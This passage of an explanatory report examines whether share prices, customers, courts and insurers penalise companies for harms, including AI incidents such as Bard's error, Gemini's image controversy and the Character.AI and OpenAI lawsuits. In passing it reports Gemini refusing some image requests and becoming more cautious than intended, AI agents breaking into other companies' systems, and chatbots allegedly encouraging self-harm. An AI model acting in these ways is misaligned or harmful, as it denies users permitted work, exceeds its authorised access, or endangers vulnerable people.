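Some later work suggests otherwise. Dang, Puwanenthiren and colleagues, in *Reputational Risk*, studied US-listed companies from 2007 to 2021 and found that those with more environmental reputation risk were more prone to share-price crashes. Mirova also points out that the 2005 study's data end before social media and mainstream sustainable investing, either of which may have made pollution more damaging to a company's reputation. That concern is reasonable, but the crashes don't show that reputation caused the losses, because investors may sell a polluter's shares for fear of fines. Brady and his co-authors tested for reputational losses more directly by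 comparing the fall in value with the legal penalties.

Companies behave as though harming strangers hurts their reputation. Cai, Raghunandan and colleagues, in *Reputation-Building Actions After Corporate Social Irresponsibility*, classified 21,932 press releases and found that companies did more to improve their image after being exposed for serious environmental or social misconduct. These efforts typically did nothing for the people harmed. Companies aimed them at consumers whatever the violation, and also at employees and shareholders after environmental violations. This is roughly what Klein and Leffler's theory would predict.

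### The dispute over cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are the closest precedent in technology. The company usually didn't intend the harm, an outside attacker deserves much of the blame, and the victims are often the company's customers.

Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025), in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, examined 776 incidents at US-listed companies between 2012 and 2022. They reported that share prices fell 0.15% on the day the news appeared and 0.30% over three days. They multiplied the one-day fall by the companies' average market value, $206 billion, to get an average loss of $309 million.

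Multiplying the average percentage fall in share price by the average company value can badly overstate the average loss. If a $1 billion company's shares fall by 3% and a $99 billion company's shares don't move, the average fall is 1.5% and the average value is $50 billion, which multiply to $750 million. The actual average loss is $15 million. The same problem probably affects the real sample, because smaller companies' shares fell more. After attacks that received wide news coverage, the smaller half of companies lost 0.79% over three days, while the larger half lost a statistically insignificant 0.06%. The effect is also harder to detect over the 21 days around the news, when the average fall was 0.19%, which could easily be chance.

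Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity*, question whether there is a reliable effect. They filtered 106,248 headlines down to 167 incidents at 73 companies over the same years, and found that share prices fell by an average of 0.89% over three days, or 0.74% after adjusting for market movements. Earlier researchers had found falls of about this size and considered them statistically significant, but Celeny and colleagues argue that the usual test overstates their significance.

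The usual test divides the average fall by its standard error, which measures how much the average would vary through luck. The result is a t-statistic, and by convention researchers take it seriously if it is beyond about 2 in either direction. The fall of 0.89% has a t-statistic of −1.95, which is borderline. But the standard error is too small if the incidents aren't independent of one another, or if shares are more volatile around an attack than on ordinary days. Many of the companies were technology firms whose shares tend to move together, so ten falls may be worth fewer than ten separate pieces of evidence. In Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, a later version of the study, the authors add that attacks on one company have been found to increase uncertainty about its rivals. The corrected statistic is

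t = A√n / (s√(1 + (n − 1)r))

where A is the average abnormal return after dividing each one by the share's normal volatility, and s is how widely these scaled returns vary between incidents. The number of companies is n, and r is the average correlation between their abnormal returns.

Even a tiny correlation matters when there are many companies. In a subset with 48 companies and 126 incidents, r was only 0.012, but this raises the square root containing r from 1 to 1.25, which shrinks the t-statistic by a fifth. With the market benchmark, correcting for correlation changed this subset's t-statistic from −2.58 to −2.10, and also correcting for volatility changed it to −1.23. In the full sample, the two corrections together changed the t-statistic for the headline fall of 0.89% from −1.95 to −0.16.

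After the correction, the estimated fall is just as large, but luck can't be ruled out as the cause. The correction arguably goes too far, because correlation between companies matters mainly when their incidents happen on the same days, and these were spread over a decade. The allowance for volatility is harder to dispute, and in the subset it was enough by itself to make the result statistically insignificant. The 776-incident study is vulnerable to the same objection, because its t-statistic of −2.16 would drop below 2 in absolute value if it shrank by a tenth.

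Celeny and colleagues did find that data breaches seemed to hurt firms, with an associated fall of about 1.3%. That makes sense if customers care more about stolen personal data than about a hijacked Twitter account. However, Celeny and colleagues tested ten kinds of incident, and with that many tests, one is quite likely to look significant by chance. Other measures of cost are modest too. They cite a study by Romanosky of more than 12,000 cyber incidents, in which the average cost was $6 million but the median was only $170,000, about what a typical firm spends on IT security in a year.

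### What carries over to AI

Of these findings, the difference between harming customers and harming strangers probably applies best to AI. A chatbot that gives paying users dangerous advice resembles a mis-sold financial product, and investors have good reason to expect lost business. An AI agent that breaks into an unrelated company's computers harms strangers, as pollution does. Judging by the pollution studies, most of the pressure on firms in such cases will have to come from legal penalties, which is discouraging where the law on AI harm is unsettled.

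The very large multiples are a poor guide to most AI incidents. False accounts show that managers lied, which gives investors reason to doubt everything else they say. An AI system that fails in a way its developer didn't foresee gives much less reason for distrust. Cyberattacks and industrial accidents seem closer comparisons, and share prices fall by around 1% after those. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali cite a study of 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries, after which share prices fell by an average of 0.76% on the day and 1.26% on the next, without subtracting legal penalties. A developer that knew its model was dangerous and hid the evidence would be much more like the companies that falsified their accounts.

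The size of the leading AI companies also matters. In the British study, larger companies suffered smaller reputational losses relative to their value, although this result was sensitive to the treatment of extreme cases. A 0.3% fall at a company worth $2 trillion is still $6 billion. But if its shares routinely move by 1% or 2% a day for other reasons, neither investors nor its managers could tell that the incident had caused a loss, so the managers would be unlikely to change course because of it.

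Two findings about cyberattacks may also apply to AI. After an attack, share prices fell about 1.5 percentage points more at companies with stronger data-privacy policies. If the same holds for AI, a developer that sells itself on safety has more to lose from an incident than a rival that makes no such promise. A company's first attack cost it 0.79% over three days, while later ones cost a statistically insignificant 0.14%. Investors may likewise stop reacting to AI incidents as they become routine, even if the harm to victims stays the same.

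All of these studies begin after someone has discovered the misconduct and named the company. They measure L and R in the spending model, but not the chances that a harm becomes known and that someone traces it to the company. Karpoff and colleagues very roughly estimated the chance of getting caught for false accounts by comparing enforcement actions with the number of companies that had to correct their published figures. They got 40% or 80%, depending on how many of those corrections were innocent. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI, where the harm may leave no corrected document behind. Fraud continued despite these odds and losses of 38%. Enforcement actions rose from about 8 a year in 1978–1984 to 39 a year in 1994–2002, though stricter policing may explain some of the increase.

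## Do share prices fall when AI systems cause harm?

Share prices probably fall, on average, when a company's AI system fails. But few economists have measured the effect, and the one very large estimate is based on only five firms. The two best-known falls, both at Alphabet, followed mistakes that injured nobody. The reason for a fall matters, because a company whose value drops over dangerous AI has a reason to make it safer, while one whose AI looks worse than a rival's may have a reason to develop it faster.

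### Failures at listed companies

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024), an event study of 120 failures of AI services at listed companies, found that the companies lost value. Inaccuracy cost them the most, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness, in that order. Small companies lost more than large ones, as they do after cyberattacks.

The order fits Klein and Leffler's theory fairly well, since an inaccurate service fails paying customers, while an unfair one often hurts people who aren't customers, such as rejected job applicants. But it fits equally well with the idea that investors care whether the product works and don't care about harm as such.

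A sample of 120 events is also small for ranking four types. Suppose there were 30 of each, and that a typical share price moves by 2% a day for company-specific reasons unrelated to the event. Over three days, those movements would typically amount to about 3.5%, and averaging over 30 events would leave a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points for each type. Two types would have to differ by about 1.8 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Cyberattacks reduce companies' market value by less than 1% on average, so if AI failures are similar, another sample could easily rank the four types differently. The finding that companies lose value overall is more reliable because it draws on all 120 events.

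Song and colleagues also found that failures in recent years cost more than earlier ones. So far, this suggests that investors are not getting used to AI incidents. The cost may have risen because AI matters more to companies' sales than it once did, or because the later failures were worse. The article appeared in November 2024, too early to cover the AI agents that broke into other companies' systems in 2026.

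The very large estimate comes from Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* They studied AI incidents at five US banks and financial services firms and report an average short-term loss of 21.04%. Five firms are too few to support a comparison with Karpoff and colleagues' study of 585 cases of companies publishing false accounts, even though the average loss is more than half as large as the one in that study. One firm losing 85% and four losing 5% each would produce an average of 21%, and the effects of unrelated news may not cancel out across so few firms.

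The five firms also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than firms without AI incidents. The incidents may have weakened the five firms. Struggling firms may also rush new systems into use, and their shares may drop sharply on any bad news.

Durongkadej and colleagues found that the damage spread to the rest of the financial industry, which lost 0.13% over three days. This small loss is hard to interpret because share prices may dip slightly after any AI news. In *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?*, Keil, Martin and Schiereck studied 526 AI-related announcements by large European companies between 2015 and 2024. Shares fell by an average of 0.176% in the three days around the announcements, even though these were ordinary corporate news and not reports of harm.

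Losses may also spread to a company's business customers. In *When AI ethics fail and trigger negative spillovers on customer firms*, Dong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used an event study and reported that a firm's customers suffer losses when its AI ethics fail. They also looked for the combinations of circumstances in which these losses occur. If the result holds up, it supports Tsoy's assumption that deployers lose money when the AI they buy goes wrong.

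### When investors saw it coming

A share price reacts to an event only if investors learn something new from it. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Jiang, Neyland, Wang and Zhang (2026) that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk to investors.

When a company's share price falls only slightly after an AI incident, the obvious explanation is that investors had already allowed for it. Suppose an incident would cost a company $1 billion and investors think it has a 30% chance of happening. The company is then worth $300 million less beforehand. If the incident happens, its value falls by the other $700 million, and an event study measures only that second fall. If investors had been 90% sure, the fall would be only $100 million, yet the company would still bear the full $1 billion. A small reaction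 can therefore mean either that the incident cost the company little or that investors expected it. This makes it hard to judge from share prices how strong a company's incentive to avoid harm is, especially when its AI products get bad press every few weeks.

A less reassuring explanation is that a warning makes it harder for shareholders to sue the company for misleading them, so a sentence in an annual report could lower the expected legal penalty without making any product safer. The companies that disclose AI risks may also differ from those that don't. Wang and Yen, in *Does AI bring value to firms?*, found that investors place a positive value on disclosed AI risk factors, and interpreted this as a reward for being aware of the risks. But Mirova's *AI cybersecurity and digital ethics Valuation and portfolio optimisation* summarises research in which the same kind of disclosure predicted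 a higher risk of sudden large losses. Both results make sense if the companies that use AI most have the most to gain from it and the most to warn about, in which case the warning itself may have little effect.

### Do investors charge for the risk in advance?

If investors anticipate harm, a careless company's share price should fall before any incident happens. In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) looked for such falls in the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They assumed that the release made investors take the risks of AI more seriously, and asked which companies lost value as a result.

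Their model describes a company by how heavily it uses AI, z, and how well it manages social risks such as data leaks and unsafe products, s. Both run from 0 to 1. Using AI raises the company's normal profit, but also the probability of a sudden loss:

p = p₀ + η·z·(1 − s)²

p₀ is the probability of a loss for a company that uses no AI, and η measures how dangerous AI is when it is poorly managed. Because of the square, the worst-managed companies gain the most from improving. For example, suppose p₀ is 1% and η is 8%. A company that uses AI as heavily as possible (z = 1) has a 6.1% chance of a loss if its management is poor (s = 0.2) and a 1.3% chance if it is good (s = 0.8). For a company that uses little AI (z = 0.2), the same improvement lowers the chance only from 2.0% to 1.1%. Poor management also makes any loss larger.

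In the model, investors pay less for such a company because its expected profit is lower and because they dislike sudden large losses, so they demand a higher return for holding its shares. Small changes in the required return have large effects on a company's value. A company expected to earn $100 million a year forever is worth $1,250 million if investors require an 8% return, and $1,176 million, almost 6% less, if they require 8.5%.

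To measure s, Ceccarelli and Wang used ESG ratings, the scores that agencies give companies for their environmental, social and governance record. In their sample of 1,830 US companies, the worst-rated fifth lost 2.9% relative to the market over the two weeks, while the best-rated fifth gained about 1%, which gives the reported gap of 4 percentage points. The gap came almost entirely from companies that were both badly rated and heavily exposed to AI, as the model predicts. Only the social part of the rating mattered, and scores for data privacy had the strongest link with returns. Companies with better ratings also later had fewer cyberattacks and data breaches, in 2023 and 2024, so the ratings seem to partly reflect how well a company avoids trouble.

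Ceccarelli and Wang excluded technology companies to separate the effects of using AI from those of developing it. Their result therefore applies to companies that use AI, such as banks and retailers, and only indirectly to the companies that train the models.

The main rival explanation is that investors were reacting to the promise of AI, which moved many shares after ChatGPT's release. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, 2024) found that companies whose workers' tasks were most exposed to generative AI outperformed the least exposed by 0.44% a day over the same two weeks. If badly rated companies were also worse placed to benefit from AI, they would have fallen behind even if investors had ignored risk. Ceccarelli and Wang have a fairly good answer. Adding measures of AI exposure to their analysis hardly changed the effect of the ratings, and analysts didn't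 lower their profit forecasts for badly rated companies relative to the others. In the options market, insurance against a very large fall became relatively more expensive for badly rated companies, as the risk explanation predicts.

A bigger worry is that other news may explain the result. In the three days around ChatGPT's release, the effect of the ratings was small and could easily have been chance. It became statistically significant only over longer windows, which included more unrelated news. On the day of the release, the head of the US central bank signalled smaller interest-rate rises, and the S&P 500 index of large American companies rose by about 3%. Investors may have needed days to see what ChatGPT could do, which would be a reason to use longer windows. The result also held in a test designed for events that affect every company at once, but that test can't separate the effect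 of ChatGPT from that of everything else that happened in those two weeks.

A second test comes from 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Press reports at the time linked the decision to disagreements about safety. Over the next few days, the shares of badly rated companies again did worse than those of better-rated ones, especially among companies with high AI exposure. The gap was smaller this time, and it may partly reflect investors' reaction to turmoil at the leading AI developer rather than concern that AI is dangerous.

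Ceccarelli and Wang's evidence from the following two years is harder to accept. If investors demand extra return for holding risky shares, those shares should on average earn more afterwards. Among companies with high AI exposure, the badly rated ones did outperform the well rated ones in 2023 and 2024, by 0.08% to 0.09% a day, or about 21% a year, after adjusting for standard risk factors. But if investors had suddenly required that much extra return, even for just two years, the badly rated shares should have immediately fallen by roughly a third. The actual gap was about 5 points. Most of the later gain probably had another cause, perhaps luck, since the test used only the best and worst rated of 211 highly exposed companies. Ceccarelli and Wang put little weight on the size of the gain.

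Another objection, a theoretical one, is that an investor who owns shares in hundreds of companies needn't fear an accident at any one of them, because it barely affects the whole portfolio. She will still pay less for shares in a company she expects to lose money on accidents, but she has no reason to demand an extra return for the risk. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, starts from this standard view and asks which AI risks are widespread enough to matter to such an investor. Shen sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 by the kind of AI risk they covered and estimated how strongly each company's shares responded to surprises in the coverage.

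Only news about misinformation had a reliable effect on the returns that investors required. Companies whose shares responded most positively to it earned about half a percentage point a month more than those whose shares responded most negatively. This effect may have little to do with harm, because coverage of misinformation peaked when governments were making AI policy, such as when the European Union passed its AI Act. Shen interprets the effect as a response to how clear the rules were. News about privacy and security had no reliable effect, although data privacy had the strongest link with returns in Ceccarelli and Wang's study. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because one concerns a burst of alarm in late 2022 and the other a steady premium over ten years. Together they make it plausible that investors sometimes value companies less for using AI carelessly, even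 before it causes harm, but they don't show that investors do this consistently.

Even if the charge is real, it is a poorly targeted incentive, because in Ceccarelli and Wang's account investors judge a company by its overall record on matters such as privacy. A bank that spends another month testing its chatbot gains nothing from these investors unless the rating agency, or someone else they trust, notices the extra testing.

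### Two bad days for Alphabet

In February 2023 Google announced Bard, a chatbot to compete with ChatGPT. An advertisement showed Bard wrongly crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Reuters reported the mistake on 8 February. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, closed 7.7% lower that day, a loss of about $100 billion in market value.

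Other events could also explain part of the fall. The S&P 500 fell by about 1.1% on the same day. Microsoft had presented a version of Bing built on OpenAI's technology the day before, and Google's event in Paris on the 8th left many investors unimpressed. Alphabet's shares had also risen by more than 4% on the 7th, so part of the fall reversed the previous day's gain. The shares lost roughly another 4% on the 9th and didn't return to their earlier price until early April, about two months after the mistake.

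Google said the error showed the need for rigorous testing and that it was starting a programme with outside testers that week. It opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

The fall in Google's share price is hard to explain as punishment for harm, because a wrong answer about a telescope injures nobody and Bard had no public users yet. The mistake did suggest that Google, whose income depends on people trusting it to answer questions, had fallen behind in a technology that might replace its search engine. Outsiders soon found errors in Microsoft's demonstration too, including figures that Bing had made up while summarising a financial report by the clothing company Gap. Microsoft's shares had no one-day fall close to that size, perhaps because investors saw it as the challenger, with little of the search market to lose.

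The second case came a year later, when users found that Gemini drew some German soldiers as black or Asian when asked for pictures of them in 1943, and refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February 2024. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive in charge, explained that Google had tuned the model to show a range of people and had failed to allow for cases where a range made no sense. He said the model had also become more cautious than Google intended.

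On Monday 26 February, four days after the pause, Alphabet's shares fell 4.4%, or very roughly $80 billion, while the S&P 500 lost about 0.4%. The following day, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that Gemini's responses were unacceptable and promised structural changes and more thorough testing before launches. Gemini didn't begin to generate images of people again until late August.

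This time people did complain of harm. Some found the pictures offensive, and a popular product was giving its users a false picture of history. Still, the recovery suggests that investors were concerned about something other than this harm. The shares kept sliding into early March, then rose by more than 4% on 18 March, past their level before the fall, after Bloomberg reported that Apple was in talks to put Gemini on the iPhone. That was good news about demand from an important customer, but the report contained nothing new about whether the pictures had hurt anyone.

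A share price move on a single day is weak evidence of a scandal's effect. If Alphabet's shares ordinarily move by about 2% a day, a fall as large as the one in 2023 would be very unusual, but one as large as the 2024 fall could happen a few times a year without any scandal.

### Punishing harm or punishing weak products

The two motives often overlap, since a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice is both harmful and a poor product. If the same testing would fix both problems, it matters little which one investors had in mind. It matters more when a product is dangerous partly because it works well, as with a model that is very good at breaking into computers.

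Share prices react to competitive news even when nobody has been hurt. Alphabet fell by more than 7% on 7 May 2025, after an Apple executive testified that searches in Apple's web browser had declined and that Apple was considering AI alternatives. *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen, 2026) describes a similar episode in February 2026, when shares in the publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer declined after Anthropic released a tool for legal work such as reviewing documents. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), an exploratory study of 31 companies' share prices later that month, reports that shares fell most at companies whose income was most directly threatened by AI that modernises old software.

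More systematic studies give similar results. *Measuring AI-Driven Risk with Stock Prices* (Campos-Martins, 2024) looked for days when an event moved the share prices of major American AI companies but not the rest of the market. The causes were acquisitions, new or updated products, and AI regulation, and none were harmful incidents. However, the method would detect an incident at one company only if it also alarmed investors in the others. According to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), the shares that benefit most from AI progress do especially well around the release of major models.

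A company's share price can barely move when its AI causes serious harm that has little bearing on competition. On 1 August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot driver-assistance system and ordered it to pay about $243 million. Tesla's shares fell by 1.8% that day, but the S&P 500 fell by 1.6%, and Tesla usually moves more than the market does. The abnormal return was therefore close to zero. Tesla was worth around $1 trillion, so the award would have justified a fall of only 0.02%, even if investors had expected none of it. Investors may also have expected an appeal to reduce it. An effect that small can't be detected in the share price, so the lack of a reaction doesn't show that investors thought the crash unimportant.

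If investors respond mainly to competitive strength, managers face conflicting incentives. The Bard episode made a careless demonstration extremely expensive, and Google promised more testing. But it also showed that a company's shares can fall when it seems to be losing the race. Askell and colleagues expected this kind of competitive pressure to push developers into cutting corners. An executive who wanted to avoid another such fall could check the next advertisement more carefully, launch the next model sooner, or both.

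Rivalry also makes the measurements less reliable. Johannesson and colleagues, who work at an economics consultancy, give the example of the chipmaker Intel, whose shares fell in July 2020 when it announced delays, while those of its competitor AMD rose. Suppose a company's bad news raises a rival's share price by 5%, and the rival makes up a fifth of the industry index that researchers use as a benchmark. The index rises by 1%. If the company's shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the index, researchers will expect them to rise by 1.2%, and will record a fall of 5% as an abnormal return of −6.2%. The opposite error can occur if an incident at one AI developer makes investors nervous about all of them, because the benchmark falls too and the loss looks smaller than it was.

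Better figures would require matching a large number of incidents with share prices. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 AI incidents recorded between January 2016 and September 2026, but they didn't observe what the incidents cost, and they leave the link to share returns for future research. In *Mapping the unknown*, written for the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, Alfi and Cone (2026) say that nobody knows the total cost of AI incidents because nobody tracks it consistently.

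Even if every incident were matched to a company, there would still be large gaps in the evidence. Allmendinger and colleagues could compare 1,901 incidents with a company's filings before and after the event. Of these, 76% involved Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon or Microsoft, which are all too large for a typical incident to show up in the share price. OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet, but it has no publicly traded shares.

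## What do customers, courts and insurers add to the cost?

OpenAI has no share price that could fall after an incident, but its subscribers can cancel, injured users can sue, and insurers can refuse to cover the damage. Lost subscribers have so far cost AI companies very little relative to their revenue. Lawsuits have led to bigger changes in products, although *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026) found no court that had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by 25 October 2026.

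### How people judge a brand after an AI error

People forgive a brand more readily when an algorithm made the mistake than when an employee did, according to eight experiments in *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021). The paper's explanation is that people think an algorithm is less capable than a person of intending what it does, so they hold it less responsible.

This alone would make reputation a weaker deterrent for AI errors than for human ones. But the participants were less lenient when the algorithm had human features such as a name, learned from data, did a subjective task, or interacted with the customer. All of these apply to a modern chatbot, so its maker probably can't count on much forgiveness.

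A company can also soften the reaction by how it describes its precautions. In *When Algorithms Go Bad*, a summary for marketers, Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi advise companies to publicise technological supervision of their algorithms, because consumers then respond less negatively to a failure. Brooks, in *Sorry, Siri*, quotes Srinivasan's advice that companies using human supervisors may be wiser not to mention them. If consumers do react this way, a company gets credit for supervising its algorithms with software but not with people, regardless of which catches more errors.

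Later research suggests that customers can judge chatbots harshly. *Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022) analysed nearly half a million chatbot conversations at a telecoms company and found that customers who arrived angry were less satisfied when the chatbot seemed more human. *Chatbots and Mental Health* (De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues, 2024) tested companion apps with messages from users in distress. The apps often failed to respond appropriately, and people who read risky or unhelpful replies reacted badly.

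However, when a careless developer's AI fails, its rivals may share the blame and the cost. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) found that people generalise from one algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than they do from one person's failure to other people.

Experiments like these mostly measure attitudes, intentions and small choices, such as a donation to charity. Participants don't have to give up a product they use every day.

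### Who cancels?

In early 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel ChatGPT, at first mainly because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had donated to a political group supporting Donald Trump. The campaign grew at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply AI to the US Defense Department just after Anthropic had fallen out with the department over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before. Anthropic's Claude rose to the top of Apple's US download chart.

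The organisers soon claimed more than 1.5 million participants, including people who had only signed up or shared the campaign. Even if all of them had been paying $20 a month and left for good, OpenAI would have lost $360 million a year, less than 3% of its 2025 revenue of roughly $13 billion. The jump in uninstalls amounted to only about three extra days' worth of uninstalls. OpenAI doesn't publish cancellations, but the lasting loss may have been much smaller, since people can reinstall an app in seconds.

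The campaign may have had some effect anyway. Within days Sam Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added firmer language against domestic surveillance. Employees and journalists had objected too, so the company's response can't be attributed to the subscribers alone. The subscribers were also objecting to politics and military contracts, not to an incident in which ChatGPT had hurt somebody.

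Reports of actual injury have led fewer people to stop using a product. When Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, and by October it had 800 million. Users did not visibly leave in large numbers, though growth might have been faster without the suit.

Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI characters, faced its first wrongful-death suit in October 2024. Its monthly revenue peaked at $5.3 million, and subscriptions never brought in more than $2.8 million a month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The company only began showing advertisements in the app in mid-2025, so the peak probably came well after the suit. In December 2026 it still had 21 million user accounts to sell, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy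 auction* (2026), although many may have been inactive.

One explanation comes from Klein and Leffler's theory. An adult who uses ChatGPT to fix spreadsheets learns little about her own risk from a teenager's death, and the answers she gets are mostly useful.

### When buyers did leave

Buyers in other industries have sometimes stopped buying a dangerous product. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which simulates the AI market, collects several such cases. In 2018 the Boeing 737 made up 48% of combined deliveries of the 737 and its main rival, the Airbus A320 family. Two crashes of the 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The 737's share fell to 9% in 2020 and was still only 31% in 2024.

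Customers were responsible for only part of that. Regulators grounded the MAX from March 2019 until late 2020, so for most of that time Boeing couldn't deliver it even to loyal airlines. In 2024 the US regulator also limited Boeing's production after a panel blew off a plane in flight. The figures are good evidence that a safety failure can cost a company years of sales, but weaker evidence that customers impose that cost without help from regulators.

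The diabetes drug Avandia is a better test of customers' own choices, because doctors could switch patients to a close substitute. After a 2007 analysis linked the drug to heart problems and the US regulator added its most serious warning, Avandia's share of prescriptions for its class of drugs under Medicaid, the public health programme, fell from 56% to 19% in the Northeast and from 49% to 23% in the Midwest. Chatbot users can switch just as easily, but nobody publishes an injury rate for each chatbot comparable to the published estimate doctors had of Avandia's danger.

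General Motors lost its robotaxi business, Cruise, after one of the robotaxis dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. Another car had knocked the pedestrian into the robotaxi's path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and Cruise later admitted that it had left the dragging out of its report to federal regulators. Its criminal fine was only $500,000, but General Motors had put more than $10 billion into Cruise by the time it stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024. Klein and Leffler would predict little reputational loss, because the pedestrian was a stranger to the company. Most of the damage came from the regulator's power to withdraw a permit, which chatbots don't need.

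A scandal can also hurt competitors. Dave and colleagues cite an estimate that Volkswagen's emissions cheating reduced other German carmakers' annual US sales by 23.5%, even after counting the customers they gained from Volkswagen. Those carmakers had little in common with Volkswagen except their nationality. AI developers' products are much more alike, which suggests that Longoni and colleagues' finding could matter in practice.

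In one run of the simulation by Dave and colleagues, a critical incident cost the leading AI company 36 percentage points of market share in a month, and the company later recovered to about 68% of the market. This isn't evidence that AI customers would leave, because the researchers built lasting losses into the model, based on the Boeing, Avandia and Cruise cases. The importance of timing, however, emerged from the runs and wasn't built in. A company that had a critical incident in month 7 ended with 7% to 44% of the market, while one that had its first in month 20 or later ended with 32% to 73%. If real markets work at all like this, an established developer has less to fear from an incident than a newcomer does.

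The simulation leaves out harm to users' mental health, on the grounds that it is hard to attribute to a single company. Lawyers for the families of injured chatbot users have been trying to attribute such harm to individual companies.

### The families who sued Character.AI and Google

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, who killed himself at fourteen after long and intimate conversations with its chatbots. She also sued Google, Alphabet and the app's two founders. Her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices.

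Google was a defendant because of its ties to the app. Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI's founders had returned to Google weeks before the suit, under a deal worth $2.7 billion to the startup. Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app, and that investing in a company and selling it services didn't amount to helping it do wrong.

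The defendants also argued that free-speech law protected the chatbot's words and that the app wasn't legally a product. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed Alphabet and one of the claims but let the rest of the case proceed, including the claims against Google. She wasn't prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product for claims that arose from its defects, such as the alleged lack of age checks and reporting tools, rather than from ideas expressed in the conversations.

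Judge Conway's distinction affects how much a developer gains from different precautions. Age checks and reporting tools are relatively cheap, and adding them removes some of the defects that are easiest for a plaintiff to point to. Training the model to recognise a suicidal teenager is harder and might do less to reduce the company's legal risk if other courts draw the same line, though they may not.

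No court decided whether Garcia's allegations were true. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, and she withdrew the case for good on 15 October. According to Moen, a similar suit in New York ended as part of a "global settlement" with numerous claimants, and families in Texas and Colorado also dropped their cases that month. The terms aren't in the court files. If Google's share was $100 million, which is only a guess, it would equal a little over two hours of Alphabet's 2025 revenue of more than $400 billion. The settlement also kept the companies' internal documents from coming out at a trial.

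While the lawsuits were pending, Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers in December 2024 and stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025. The second change meant giving up some business, although the company said minors made up less than a tenth of its users.

The state of Kentucky's own lawsuit alleges that chatbots encouraged users to starve or injure themselves in 2025, after Garcia had sued. If this is right, the changes took time to work. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce this behaviour in October 2026 and couldn't. One reporter's test is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the app having become safer under legal pressure.

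Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The accounts suggest that the lawsuits were a secondary cause, so the bankruptcy is weak evidence that causing harm can destroy a company. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company partly blamed its legal costs but acknowledged that the business was unsustainable without them. In 2025 it spent $10 million a month on computing, nearly twice the most it ever earned.

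The 2026 figures allow a rough upper limit on the company's legal costs. Computing and salaries together averaged about $9.5 million a month from January to August, and by August the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Its monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million, so its other spending, including legal fees, must have been less than $5 million a month. A lump-sum settlement could add to that.

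*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports a winning bid of just over $32 million for the app. Disney offered another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's technology. Together, the two bids are about 5% of the $1 billion at which investors had valued the company in 2023. The sale excludes the accounts of users under 18. A court was due to consider both bids on 7 and 8 December.

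The founders had left before any of these costs arose. Garcia still named them as defendants, but the owners and staff who stayed bore most of the loss.

### The suits against OpenAI

OpenAI has far more money than Character.AI and faces many more claims. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organisation that represents families, announced three new suits on 16 October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* describes families in a San Francisco courtroom finding out whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

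A woman suing OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replied that it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Her suit tests whether developers are liable to third parties, whom reputational costs, in theory, don't protect.

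Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count eight more states that announced suits on 14 October. The eight states use the same lawyers, and their complaints share long identical passages, many of which echo earlier claims against Meta over social media. No court has ruled on any of the state suits.

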